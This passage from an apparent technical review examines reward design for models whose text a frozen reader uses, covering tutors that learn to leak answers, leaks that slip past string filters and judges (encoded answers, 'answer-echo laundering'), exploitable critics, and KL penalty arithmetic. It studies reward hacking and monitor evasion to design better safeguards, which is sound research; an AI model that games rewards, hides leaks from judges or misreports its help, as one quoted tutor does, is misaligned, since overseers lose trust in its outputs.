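By a further theorem, any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. This result depends heavily on how drift is defined, so it does not prove that readable text must reduce accuracy. To get the highest possible reward, a model must always give the most likely answer and never any other. Human language gives every answer some probability, so the divergence is infinite even if the model's reasoning is ordinary English. By the same measure, a generator that always wrote the single best plain-English query for each question would have drifted infinitely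 far. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping text readable, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this theorem with any.

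## When does the generator hand over the answer instead of helping to find it?

A generator whose text the reader sees can earn the reward with odd wording that gets the right answer out of the reader, but writing the answer in the text is simpler.

### Why a stated answer earns more than a hint

A hint leaves some of the work to the reader, and the reader can get that work wrong. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the reader gets each step right 70% of the time. Without help, it solves the problem 34% of the time. A hint that does one step for it raises this to 49%, and one that does two steps raises it to 70%. If the generator states the answer, the reader only has to copy it, which language models do very reliably. Every step the generator takes over increases the reward, so training can move gradually from hints to answers.

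Experiments with hints also show larger gains when the hint is closer to the final answer. *H²R* (2026) tested eight models on mathematics problems made up of three linked questions. Giving the models the correct answer to the first question raised their accuracy on the last one by an average of 5.5 points. The answer to the second question, on which the last one builds directly, raised it by 8.0 points.

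*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) gives two examples from a generator that writes hints for problems another model has failed. On one geometry problem, an 18-word hint that named only a strategy led to a correct solution in one of eight attempts, while a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations led to one in three of eight. On the other problem, the results were one of eight and four of eight. With so few attempts per hint, these figures are rough.

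*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) shows an extreme case in a common test of explanations, in which one model uses an explanation to predict another model's output. The researchers disguised the category names so that the predicting model could not rely on what it already knew. Under this condition, an "explanation" that only named the predicted category beat every real method they tested.

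### Known answers and guessed answers

Some generators receive the correct answer during training. Xia and colleagues' hint writer gets a full reference solution, as do Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, which learn to explain known solutions. When such a generator leaks the answer, that answer is always right, so an end-task reward never discourages leaking.

Other generators see only the question, so any answer they state is a guess. The reader usually cannot tell whether that answer is based on evidence. If the reader always copies it, the system is exactly as accurate as the generator. Leaking therefore earns more reward when the generator is right more often than the reader would be with an honest hint. This is common in tutoring, where a strong tutor helps a weak student. A small generator with a large reader has less to gain from leaking, which fits Batorski and Swoboda's finding that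 leaks did more harm with larger readers.

Even imperfect guesses can raise the average score. In *H²R*, a hint containing a model's own answers to the first two questions helped more than a hint containing the correct answer to only one of them. It helped less than a hint containing both correct answers, and its errors could carry over into the final answer.

### The tutoring experiment

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured the effect of penalizing a tutor for leaking answers. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student is a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On their mathematics problems, the student alone is right about 25% of the time, and the tutor before training about 66%. The tutor does not receive the answer and is instructed not to reveal one.

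In half of the dialogues the student starts with an attempt at the problem, and in the other half the tutor speaks first. After at most 16 turns, the student writes eight solutions with the whole conversation still in view, and r_sol is the share of these that are correct. A judge model then checks the conversation twice for leakage and twice for helpfulness, which includes faults such as overlong messages. Apart from small terms for format and length, the reward is:

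r = r_sol − λ · [at least one check fails]

The bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if not. GRPO compares eight dialogues per problem, with a KL penalty of β = 0.001. On 500 new problems, a judge from a different model family measured how often the tutor leaked the solution:

| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
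| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Fixed reward of −1 after any failed check | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Judges' checks only, without r_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With no penalty for leaking, the student's solve rate rose to about 61%, close to the tutor's own 66%, as we would expect if the student mostly copied. The KL penalty did not prevent this. The untrained tutor already leaked fairly often, so training only had to make leaking more common.

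Even the smallest penalty, λ = 0.5, changed the result considerably. The tutor leaked the answer slightly less often than the untrained tutor, yet helped the student almost three times as much. It had learned either to teach better or to give the answer away in ways the judges missed.

Leaking the answer increases the generator's expected reward whenever it raises the solve rate by more than the penalty λ times the added risk of a failed check. The penalty needed to prevent leaking therefore depends on the judges' accuracy as well as on the task. For example, if an honest dialogue gives a solve rate of 0.4 and a leak gives 0.9, λ = 0.5 removes the advantage when the judges catch every leak and fail no honest dialogue. If they catch only 70% of leaks, λ has to exceed 0.71.

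The results don't change steadily as the penalty λ increases. The leak rate rose from 10.6% to 18.4% when λ increased from 0.75 to 1.0, and the tutor did better on both measures at λ = 1.25 than at λ = 1.0. The choice of test problems can't fully explain these differences in leak rate. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report one result per setting, so variation between training runs is a likely cause. The table shows a clear trade-off overall, but not which penalty is best.

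Giving every dialogue that fails a check the same reward of −1 removes an incentive to state the answer. Under the ordinary formula, a failed dialogue still earns more if the student gets the answer right, so a tutor that has already failed may as well state it. The tutor trained with the fixed reward leaked about as rarely as the one trained with λ = 1.5. It helped less without private reasoning (a gain of 12.6 points against 21.2) but more when both tutors could reason privately before each message (20.5 against 17.0), so the results don't establish which formula is better.

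A tutor can also go too far in withholding the answer. The tutor trained only to satisfy the judges helped less than the untrained one. LearnLM 2.0, a commercial tutoring model, gave away the answer in only 0.9% of dialogues, but it raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points.

One published dialogue shows why checking for leakage is not enough. The problem is to find the correct result after a student presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9. The original number was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 says that the answer is 81, claims it isn't giving the answer away, and praises the student for repeating it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as an example of good guidance, although the tutor leaked an answer and the answer was wrong.

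### Leaks that a string filter misses

The simplest leak detector searches the generator's text for the reference answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with low penalties often used fragments such as "2+3=?", which leave the student only trivial arithmetic. A search for "5" would miss this leak. The scoring guide in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tutors, counts "20 + 4" as a leak when the answer is 24.

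A hint can also leak the answer by approximating it. Xia and colleagues present one hint as conceptual, but it describes the result as "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25, so the hint gives away most of the answer and is also slightly inaccurate.

String filters also raise false alarms. The answer may already appear among the numbers in the problem. Or the tutor may be confirming what the student has just worked out, which *EduFair-Bench* doesn't count as a leak, so a useful filter has to check who stated the answer first.

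More elaborate rules do not solve the problem. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built a checker that looks for answers, related numbers, equations and decisive operations. After revision, it classified all 200 of its development cases correctly. On 200 new cases, which used encoded forms of the answer, it caught none of the 100 leaks, while a model-based check caught 83. Training that penalised only the leaks caught by the rule-based checker would reward the generator for finding leaks that the checker misses.

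Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) combine the two methods in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*. They search for the answer's digits and send only the matches to a model judge. This removes false alarms, but an answer spelled out in words may never reach the judge. They also found that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' trained tutor leaked the answer in 17% to 83% of conversations, depending on how the student behaved, so a leak rate measured with one cooperative student may not hold for others.

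**Testing the text on its own.** A different kind of test asks whether the reader can produce the answer from the generator's text without seeing the question. This catches "2+3=?", because the reader can do the sum. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used the test on explanations of a model's predictions and turned it into a reward:

r = α · p(answer | question, text) − (1 − α) · p(answer | text)

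Here α sets the balance between the two terms, and "answer" means the model's own prediction, correct or not. With α = 0.5, a text that states the answer outright scores about 0, because the reader succeeds with or without the question. A text that gives the reader an 80% chance of succeeding with the question but 30% without it scores 0.25.

For one model, a related training method modestly reduced the share of explanations that leaked the answer, from 85.6% to 75.2%, while the reinforcement learning version was unstable. The predicting model was learning during this training, so it was not frozen. When Hase and colleagues judged 600 cases by hand, the automatic test detected about 80% of the explanations they considered leaks.

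### Does a leaked answer do any harm?

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, which makes copying the easiest way to succeed. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the frozen student instead attempts a new problem after the dialogue. The new problem needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. The program also replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", so the student can use only its own earlier messages.

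Two model-judged checks set the reward to −0.2 if the tutor says something false or hands over the solution, whatever the student's result. Otherwise, the reward depends on how much of the gap between the student's earlier score and a perfect score has closed, and is reduced for long messages and reasoning. There is no KL penalty.

| Tutor | Solution handed over | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
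| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 93% | 0.14 |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' trained tutor | 83% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 0.21 |
| New tutor, 27 billion parameters | 9% | 0.29 |
| New tutor, 4 billion parameters | 31% | 0.25 |
| The same 4-billion-parameter tutor, trained without gates | 61% | 0.23 |

The tutors that nearly always gave the solution away still produced a gain on new problems. Some tutors did better, but the ones that gave solutions away were also older models that made more factual errors, so leakage may not explain the difference.

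Comparing the tutors trained with and without gates is more informative, because they are the same size and were otherwise trained the same way. Removing the gates doubled how often the tutor handed over the solution but barely changed the student's gain. Macina and colleagues conclude that handing over the solution neither raises nor lowers this reward. Testing the student on a new problem therefore removes the tutor's incentive to give away the solution, but doesn't train it to stop.

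This doesn't show that leakage is harmless to people. The student is frozen, so it "learns" only by consulting its own earlier messages. If it repeats a method that the tutor dictated, that message is as useful to it as one it worked out itself. A person who copies a solution may remember much less of it than one who works it out, and the study included no human learners. Each version of the 4-billion-parameter tutor also comes from a single training run.

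Hiding the tutor's words leaves another loophole. The tutor can state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, so the answer still appears in the student's words, which remain visible. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering", and their correctness gate now rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

Leak rates from the two tutoring studies are not comparable. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found leaks in 29.3% of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's dialogues, while Macina and colleagues found them in 93%, using a different judge, different instructions and longer dialogues. In training, the newer study's gate also counts it as a leak when the tutor names the key method before the student has made an attempt, even in a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?"

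### Gates, discounts and blocked replies

Leaking the answer earns no extra reward under the hidden-words test, so Macina and colleagues could use the same penalty for every model size. The gates still let many leaks through. The trained tutors with 4 to 14 billion parameters gave away the solution in 25% to 32% of test dialogues. The 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9%, the same rate as before training.

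Xia and colleagues also use a penalty of −0.2 for hints that leak the answer or key calculations, but they add a second safeguard. The rest of their reward depends on p, the share of eight attempts that succeed with the hint:

signal = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The signal is 0 if every attempt succeeds, so a leaked answer that always works gets no reward even if the leak check misses it. The formula also helps avoid tied scores under GRPO, since the model that reads the hints is also being trained.

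The signal alone still favours hints that do much of the work. A hint with a 50% success rate scores 0.99, while one with a single success in eight scores 0.66. Xia and colleagues therefore reduce the reward when the correct solutions depend heavily on the hint:

reliance = log p(solution | question, hint) − log p(solution | question)

A solution that is likely only with the hint has high reliance. With this discount, the generator wrote shorter hints with fewer equations. Models trained on these hints later scored slightly higher without hints, at 24.6% against 23.7% for one model and 44.2% against 42.7% for another. The same discount could work with a frozen reader, but only if the trainer can see the reader's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

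*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes leakage control one of eight qualities that a judge scores. It compares dialogues on each quality separately before averaging, so that qualities with widely spread scores do not dominate. After training, the tutor's leakage-control score rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its accuracy score rose from 85.7 to 88.6. This design can still reward a leak that improves enough of the other seven scores.

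A guard can also block leaks before they reach the reader, without changing the generator. Kadir tested this on 599 tutor replies. A panel of judge models flagged 181 replies as leaks without the guard and none with a strict one, but the strict guard replaced 581 of the replies with prepared messages, and helpfulness ratings fell. A different tutor with a carefully written prompt and no guard had only 19 of its 599 replies flagged.

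### When handing over the answer is acceptable

A good explanation often has to mention its conclusion, so stating the answer is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

Someone who wants only a correct answer may not mind where it came from. But if the reader just copies the generator's answer, the reader may no longer be useful, and leaving it out could save money.

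A system that is supposed to show evidence fails if it leaks the answer, even if the answer is right. The user sees an answer that appears to rest on the supplied text, but that text may contain only the generator's guess. A tutor also fails if it gives the answer before the student has tried, though a worked solution may be the right help later in the lesson.

The same sentence can therefore be a leak in one dialogue and good teaching in another. To handle this, Kadir's system records, outside the conversation, whether a teacher or the platform has allowed a worked answer for the current problem. A student cannot change that record by asking for the answer.

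## Can the reward credit only what the generator adds?

An end-task reward credits the generator even when the reader could have answered correctly without it, and gives no credit for a good search if the reader misinterprets the results. Readers can often answer from memory. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the readers in the *s3* experiments, answered an average of 38.9% of questions correctly without any documents across six datasets, and 76.5% on TriviaQA.

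One remedy is to reward the generator only for the difference between the score with its help and the score without it. *s3* was built around this idea.

### How s3 trains a searcher

Jiang and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter model as the generator and a frozen 14-billion-parameter model as the reader. Each attempt runs as follows:

1. The program searches with the original question and shows the generator the results.
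2. The generator selects up to three useful documents and decides whether they are enough.
3. If they are not, it writes a new query, selects up to three of the new results and decides again.
4. When it stops or runs out of turns, the reader receives the original question and all the selected documents.

The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, compares this with plain retrieval, limited to the top three results:

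gain = A(reader with selected documents) − A(reader with plain retrieval)

A is 1 if the reader's answer contains the reference or a model judge accepts it, and 0 otherwise.

Jiang and colleagues dropped yes/no and true/false questions, because a containment test would accept "not true" when the reference is "true". They also dropped every question that the reader already answered correctly with plain retrieval. This left 70,286 of 169,615 questions. They trained with PPO and a small KL penalty for 20 steps of 120 questions each, or 2,400 examples.

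### What s3 gained

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six general datasets. IRCoT prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and search, without any training.

| Source of documents | Training examples | 7B reader | 14B reader | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.3 | 34.5 | 38.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 0 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| IRCoT, 7B | 0 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 54.0 |
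| Search-R1, 7B | 170,000 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| s3, 7B | 2,400 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

*s3* came first with all three readers, although it trained with only one of them. But its lead over Search-R1 may come from receiving more documents, since it chose from eight results per search while Search-R1 received three. When *s3* also received three, it scored 57.7% or 57.9% with Claude, depending on the number of turns, which is level with Search-R1. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult multi-fact questions, Search-R1's documents were better with every reader.

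The saving in training is more convincing. *s3* trained in 114 minutes, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1, even though each step took three times as long because the reader had to answer. However, the figure of 2,400 examples excludes the questions that were screened out. At the rate above, about 5,800 questions must be screened to find 2,400 that pass the filters.

The comparison also lacks an untrained model running the same search loop, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training. Jiang and colleagues include this test in *QAgent*, whose second training stage also rewards a frozen reader's answers. They report that a 3-billion-parameter reader scored 24.8% with the untrained agent's documents, 26.6% after the agent was trained on its own answers, and 29.2% after further training on the reader's answers. The second stage added more than the first, though its reward also included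 a hit term.

Removing the initial search with the original question from *s3* lowered average accuracy with Claude by about four points, to 55.1%. The drop was only about half a point when the generator passed on every document instead of selecting some. Jiang and colleagues suggest that selection makes a poor start worse by discarding useful documents too early.

### Which score to subtract

Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of *s3* with different measures of accuracy in the reward:

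| Accuracy measure in the reward | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.5 | 70.3 |
| Containment | 57.1 | 74.3 |
| Containment or judge | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Judge alone | 59.6 | 77.3 |
| Plain retrieval, for comparison | 51.1 | 74.6 |

Training on exact match produced worse documents than no training. This is direct evidence that a strict score can be a poor training signal when the frozen reader tends to answer in full sentences. The judge alone did slightly better than the combined measure but required more judge calls, since the combined measure uses the judge only when the containment test fails.

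To check the combined measure, three students labelled 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. The measure accepted 96.4% of the answers they considered correct, while exact match accepted 15.8%. Jiang and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as agreement with human judgement, but they cover only the correct answers, so a measure that accepted everything would score 100%. False acceptances matter at least as much in a reward, and the judge's instructions allow some of them, because the judge checks only whether the response contains a reference answer. "Doctor Strange or Doctor Doom" would pass if either name were a reference answer, though the generator in *s3* has no way to prompt for such a response.

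### What the subtraction does

Write b(x) for the reader's score on question x with plain retrieval. This score does not depend on anything the generator writes. For a given question, the direction in which training adjusts the weights is:

E[(A − b(x)) · ∇ log π] = E[A · ∇ log π] − b(x) · E[∇ log π]

The last expectation is zero. The generator's probabilities for all possible texts must add up to 1, so their changes must add up to 0:

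E[∇ log π] = Σ π · (∇π / π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting the baseline therefore leaves the expected update unchanged. On an unfiltered set of questions it could still reduce noise, though GRPO's group average and PPO's value network already provide most of that reduction. In *s3* the subtraction has no effect, because the filter keeps only questions for which b(x) is 0, so Gain Beyond RAG is the reader's accuracy on those questions.

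The selection shifts training toward questions where a better query might help, by removing those on which almost any query would succeed. The subtraction appears to have this effect but does not. Jiang and colleagues did not train a version on unfiltered questions, so the size of the benefit of the selection is unknown.

The selection also has a cost, because nothing in training penalises the generator for spoiling a question that plain retrieval already solved. Suppose plain retrieval solves 50 questions out of 100, and two searchers change the results as follows:

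| | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions solved | 10 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Solved questions spoiled | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Total correct | 59 | 57 |
| Average reward after filtering | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Training would favour searcher B, which is worse overall. *s3* has some protection, since its generator sees the plain results first and can pass them on. Its accuracy rose on all six general datasets, so it solved more questions than it spoiled. But on one medical test that used Wikipedia as its source, it scored 76.0%, against 77.9% for plain retrieval. With about 1,100 questions, that gap could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if *s3* spoiled more questions than it newly solved. A simple remedy would be to keep some already-solved questions in the training set. This needs no special penalty, because a query that spoils one of them scores 0 anyway.

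**The reward can still credit the reader's memory or luck.** If a reader guesses a question correctly 30% of the time regardless of the search results, that question has a 70% chance of passing the filter, and every query then earns 0.3 on average. A reader may also know the answer but fail because the plain results mislead it. Any query that returns pages that don't mislead it would then earn full credit.

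On a medical test of yes/no questions, with Wikipedia as the source, Claude scored 76.9% without documents, 73.3% with plain retrieval and 77.3% with *s3*. The gain from *s3* therefore depends on the baseline. It was 4.0 points over plain retrieval but only 0.4 over no retrieval.

The filter does not solve the problem of a failing reader either. Removing the easiest questions raises the share that the reader gets wrong even with good evidence. Removing questions on which every attempt fails, as Singhal and colleagues did with uninformative questions, would save compute but also discard some good searches.

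A small reader knows less, so using one can reduce the credit the generator gets for answers the reader already knew. In *QAgent*, training with a 3-billion-parameter reader was less stable than training with a 7-billion-parameter one but gave better results overall. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if a small reader can answer correctly, the documents must be sufficient.

### Comparisons that do change the training

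A comparison with the original query can affect what the generator learns if it is more than a simple subtraction. *MagicSelector* (2026), which breaks a task into smaller queries to find suitable tools for an agent, rewards improvements in ranking and counts every loss as zero:

reward = max(0, new score − original score)

Because a score below the original query's earns zero rather than a negative reward, the reward can favor erratic queries that score worse on average. If the original query scores 0.6, a query that always scores 0.7 earns 0.1. A query that scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half averages only 0.5, but its average reward is 0.15. *MagicSelector* adds a second reward term for finding all the necessary tools, which restores a penalty for some of these losses.

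Other systems test whether a search was necessary. *Search-G1* (2026) rewards an agent for relying on retrieved evidence only if the agent could not have answered from memory. When memory is enough, it rewards correct direct answers. *SAAS* (2026) deducts points for every search on questions that need none. On questions that do need searching, it deducts points only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. It applies these deductions only when the final answer is fully correct, so an agent cannot gain by searching less and getting the answer wrong.

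In both systems the agent answers the questions itself, so what it can answer from memory changes during training, and *Search-G1* has to update its estimates periodically. A frozen reader's memory doesn't change, so a trainer could test it on each question several times without documents before training and use the results throughout.

### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, reward a generator for making a frozen model more certain. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter model, asks a simulated patient questions. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model estimates the probability of each possible answer to a multiple-choice clinical question, before and after the patient's reply. The reward is:

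r = (H_before − H_after) / log K

H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure, and K is the number of options. A question the patient cannot answer scores 0, a repeated question −0.1 and a malformed output −0.25.

This reward gives credit for a useful question even if the frozen model still chooses the wrong answer. But the formula never checks which answer is correct, so it also rewards growing confidence in a wrong one. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and the frozen model initially gives the wrong one a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%:

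| Result of the question | Correct diagnosis | Wrong favourite | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply seems to confirm the favourite | 1% | 97% | 0.56 |
| The patient cannot answer | 10% | 70% | 0 |
| The generator repeats a question | 10% | 70% | −0.1 |
| The reply points to the correct diagnosis | 40% | 30% | −0.26 |

The most useful question gets the lowest reward because it makes the model less certain. Subtracting H_after from H_before doesn't help, since H_before is the same for every question in a group and cancels in GRPO. H_before matters only in comparisons with the fixed scores, where it can make an unanswerable question score higher than a useful one.

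The patient's replies come from a true medical record, so the generator cannot invent evidence. It could still favour questions whose true answers support the leading diagnosis. When the correct diagnosis is available in training, rewarding the rise in its probability would avoid this problem.

The method worked reasonably well. After 25 questions, the frozen model's accuracy was 67.5% with the untrained generator, 72.9% after supervised training on example questions and 75.6% after reinforcement learning. Echarghaoui and colleagues averaged 18 training runs, but all of them used the same 140 patients, and there was no comparison run with correctness as the reward. The penalty for repetition was not very effective, since the final generator typically asked only seven or so different questions in 25 turns.

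Echarghaoui and colleagues separately tested the answer probabilities of the algorithm that supplied the example questions. The probabilities were overconfident on these clinical cases with all five models tested, which is a reason not to treat certainty as a substitute for accuracy.

### Training search before answering

DeSA, the method in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trains one model to search and answer in two stages, so that its mistakes in answering don't affect how it learns to search. The first stage rewards the model only for retrieving text that contains the answer, and the second rewards it only when its own answer exactly matches the reference answer.

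With a 3-billion-parameter model, 7.0% of attempts had missing, repeated or invalid searches, compared with 23.4% when exact match was the only reward throughout. The retrieved text contained the answer for 64.5% of questions, up from 59.5%. Average exact match over seven datasets rose from 0.336 to 0.363, while combining the two rewards in a single stage gave 0.350. More than half of the 2.7-point gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The average gain on the other six datasets was about 1.3 points.

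The first stage has to be short. After about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while retrieval continued to improve, because the model was no longer rewarded for answering well. Starting the second stage after this collapse made training slower and less stable.

A frozen reader cannot lose its ability to answer in this way, but a searcher trained only on the first-stage reward could still exploit that reward by finding accidental matches or collecting more text. The reward does not penalize irrelevant passages, and a frozen reader would have to answer despite all of them.

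Rewarding variety does not solve this. In *QAgent*, Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of doing so, including penalties for repeated passages, but all led to severe reward hacking. They suspect that the agent added irrelevant passages in response. A fixed limit on the number of documents is safer. For example, Huang and colleagues run only the first query in each search call, so an agent cannot gain by sending several at once.

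### Credit for each search

If a generator searches several times, a single final reward treats all its queries alike. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, use a frozen critic that reads the whole attempt and the reference answer, then labels each search good or bad. If an attempt has n good searches, each gets a score of 1/n and the bad ones get 0. Training combines this with the usual GRPO score for the final answer:

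combined score = 0.25 · (search score) + 0.75 · (answer score)

Dividing by n prevents an agent from increasing its total search score by adding more good searches. The critic also provides a signal when every attempt fails and the answer scores are all zero.

But it only partly protects a good search from a failed answer. If one attempt in a group of five succeeds, each failed attempt has an answer score of −0.5. The only good search in a failed attempt gets 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so training still discourages it. The successful attempt has an answer score of 2, so even a bad search in it gets 1.5. With this weighting and five correctly formatted attempts, a good search in a failed attempt gets a positive score only if all five fail.

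The critic nevertheless raised average exact match on four multi-fact datasets from 31.0% to 34.3% for a 3-billion-parameter agent and from 35.3% to 38.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Without a critic, training collapsed after about 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger critic works better, but it lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's average to 37.7% because of the results on Bamboogle. The larger critic did better on the other three datasets.

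The agent could also exploit the critic, because the critic reads the agent's reasoning. The agent might earn better labels by describing a search as useful, or by naming a guess that the critic recognises from the reference. Zhang and colleagues argue that simple good-or-bad labels reduce the risk of reward hacking, but they did not test this directly. In a check on 20 attempts, the best of several critics agreed with human labels about 80% of the time, but it was a much stronger model than those used in training.

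*LOTAPO* (2026) assigns credit to each search by deleting the query and its results, then measuring how much less likely the reference answer becomes. This needs no judge, but two searches that find the same fact may both get almost no credit, because deleting either one leaves the fact in place. A query that contains a correct guess could also earn credit for the guess, since the deletion removes the query's words too.

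*IG-Search* (2026) instead replaces the retrieved documents with random ones for comparison. Its agent scored 0.430 with this comparison and 0.403 with one that removed the documents, a gap the paper attributes to the difference in text length. The choice of comparison did affect training here, because the comparison depended on what the agent had already written and so varied between attempts.

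## What does a KL penalty prevent, and what does it let through?

The remedies so far change what earns a reward. A KL penalty leaves the score unchanged and penalizes the generator for moving away from its reference policy. How well it suppresses an exploit depends mainly on how often the reference policy already produces that exploit.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one question, let π₀(q) be the probability that the reference policy writes the text q, and let R(q) be the average reward that q earns. Training tries to maximise:

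J(π) = Σ π(q) · R(q) − β · Σ π(q) · log( π(q) / π₀(q) )

The second sum is the KL divergence. To find the best policy, define:

π*(q) = π₀(q) · exp( R(q) / β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(q) · exp( R(q) / β )

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for R(q) and substituting the result into J gives:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Under π*, each text's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and renormalised.

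Under a KL penalty, two texts with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference policy, which *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses as its baseline. If a hint and a leaked answer both led to the correct answer every time, training would not make leaks more common relative to hints, but it would if leaks earned more reward.

### Rare exploits and common ones

Suppose an exploit always earns 1.0, while honest texts earn 0.6 because the reader still fails four times in ten. At β = 0.1, the exploit's odds rise by a factor of exp(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55. Its share of the generator's output under the best policy is then:

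| Share in the reference policy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 29% | 48% | 96% | 99.9% |

The second row starts from roughly the rate at which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor leaked solutions before training. At β = 0.1, the penalty almost eliminates the rare exploit and barely restrains the common one. If p is the exploit's share in the reference policy, keeping it below half of the output requires:

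β > (difference in reward) / log( (1 − p) / p )

That is 0.043 for the rare exploit and 0.45 for the common one. No value of β brings the share below its starting level.

A KL penalty tends to discourage strange text more than leaked answers, because strange text is usually rare in the reference policy, while a leaked answer can be an ordinary sentence. Buck and colleagues' generator, trained without a KL penalty, came to open 99.8% of its rewrites with "What is name", up from 9 in about 12,000. That change alone implies a KL divergence of at least 7.2, so a β of about 0.008 would have cancelled the whole gain of 5.8 F1 points. The tutor's increase in leakage implies a minimum divergence of only 0.8, so cancelling its extra 25 points in solve rate could take a β of about 0.3, roughly 300 times the value used.

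The same arithmetic applies to useful discoveries. If a new style of query raises the reader's accuracy from 0.6 to 1.0, but the reference policy uses it once in 10,000 attempts, its share at β = 0.1 is also 0.5%. The formula contains only rewards and reference probabilities, so a penalty strong enough to block rare exploits also blocks equally rare improvements.

### What training programs compute

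The exact divergence is a sum over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the generator has written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. For each token, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the generator:

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

If the generator gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference policy gives it 10%, K1 is 1.61 and K3 is 0.81. Both average to the true KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies less, so many programs use it.

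A program can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The choice changes what the generator learns, because an estimate with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient:

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable training | No effect on average; unstable training |
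| K3 | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Wrong gradient; stable training |

Shah and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The correct gradient gave better results, including on subjects outside the training data.

GRPO normally adds K3 to the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that this gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀). The resulting penalty mainly discourages a generator from dropping outputs that the reference policy favours, and it discourages new outputs less. For a sampled token, the pull back towards the reference policy is β · (1 − r), where r is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the generator. This pull never exceeds β, however unlikely the token is under the reference policy. With the correct gradient, the pull is β · log(1/r), which has no upper limit.

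The difference matters most for rare exploits. Suppose the choice between the exploit and honest text comes down to a single token. With GRPO's version, the exploit's final share s satisfies:

0.4 = β · [ (1 − p) / (1 − s) − p / s ]

At β = 0.1, the rare exploit ends up with 75% of the output instead of 0.5%, and the common one with 84% instead of 96%. The usual penalty therefore becomes much less effective at suppressing rare text. The generator still has to produce the exploit by chance first. With eight attempts per question, a text with a one-in-10,000 chance appears about once in 1,250 questions.

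### Choosing β

Published KL coefficients vary widely. Ma and colleagues' rewriter started at 0.001, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor used the same value, while 0.04 is a common default for GRPO. Verma recommends at least 0.001 to prevent the reward from continuing to rise while performance on separate test questions falls.

Under the exact formula, a β of 0.001 imposes almost no penalty. A reward difference of 0.4 would multiply an exploit's odds by e⁴⁰⁰, so the best policy would almost always produce the exploit unless its reference probability were practically zero. Short training runs probably protect generators more than such a small β does, because they stop long before reaching that policy.

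How much β constrains the model also depends on the reward's scale, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1. This at least doubles the differences between rewards, so β has at most half its nominal weight relative to the original reward.

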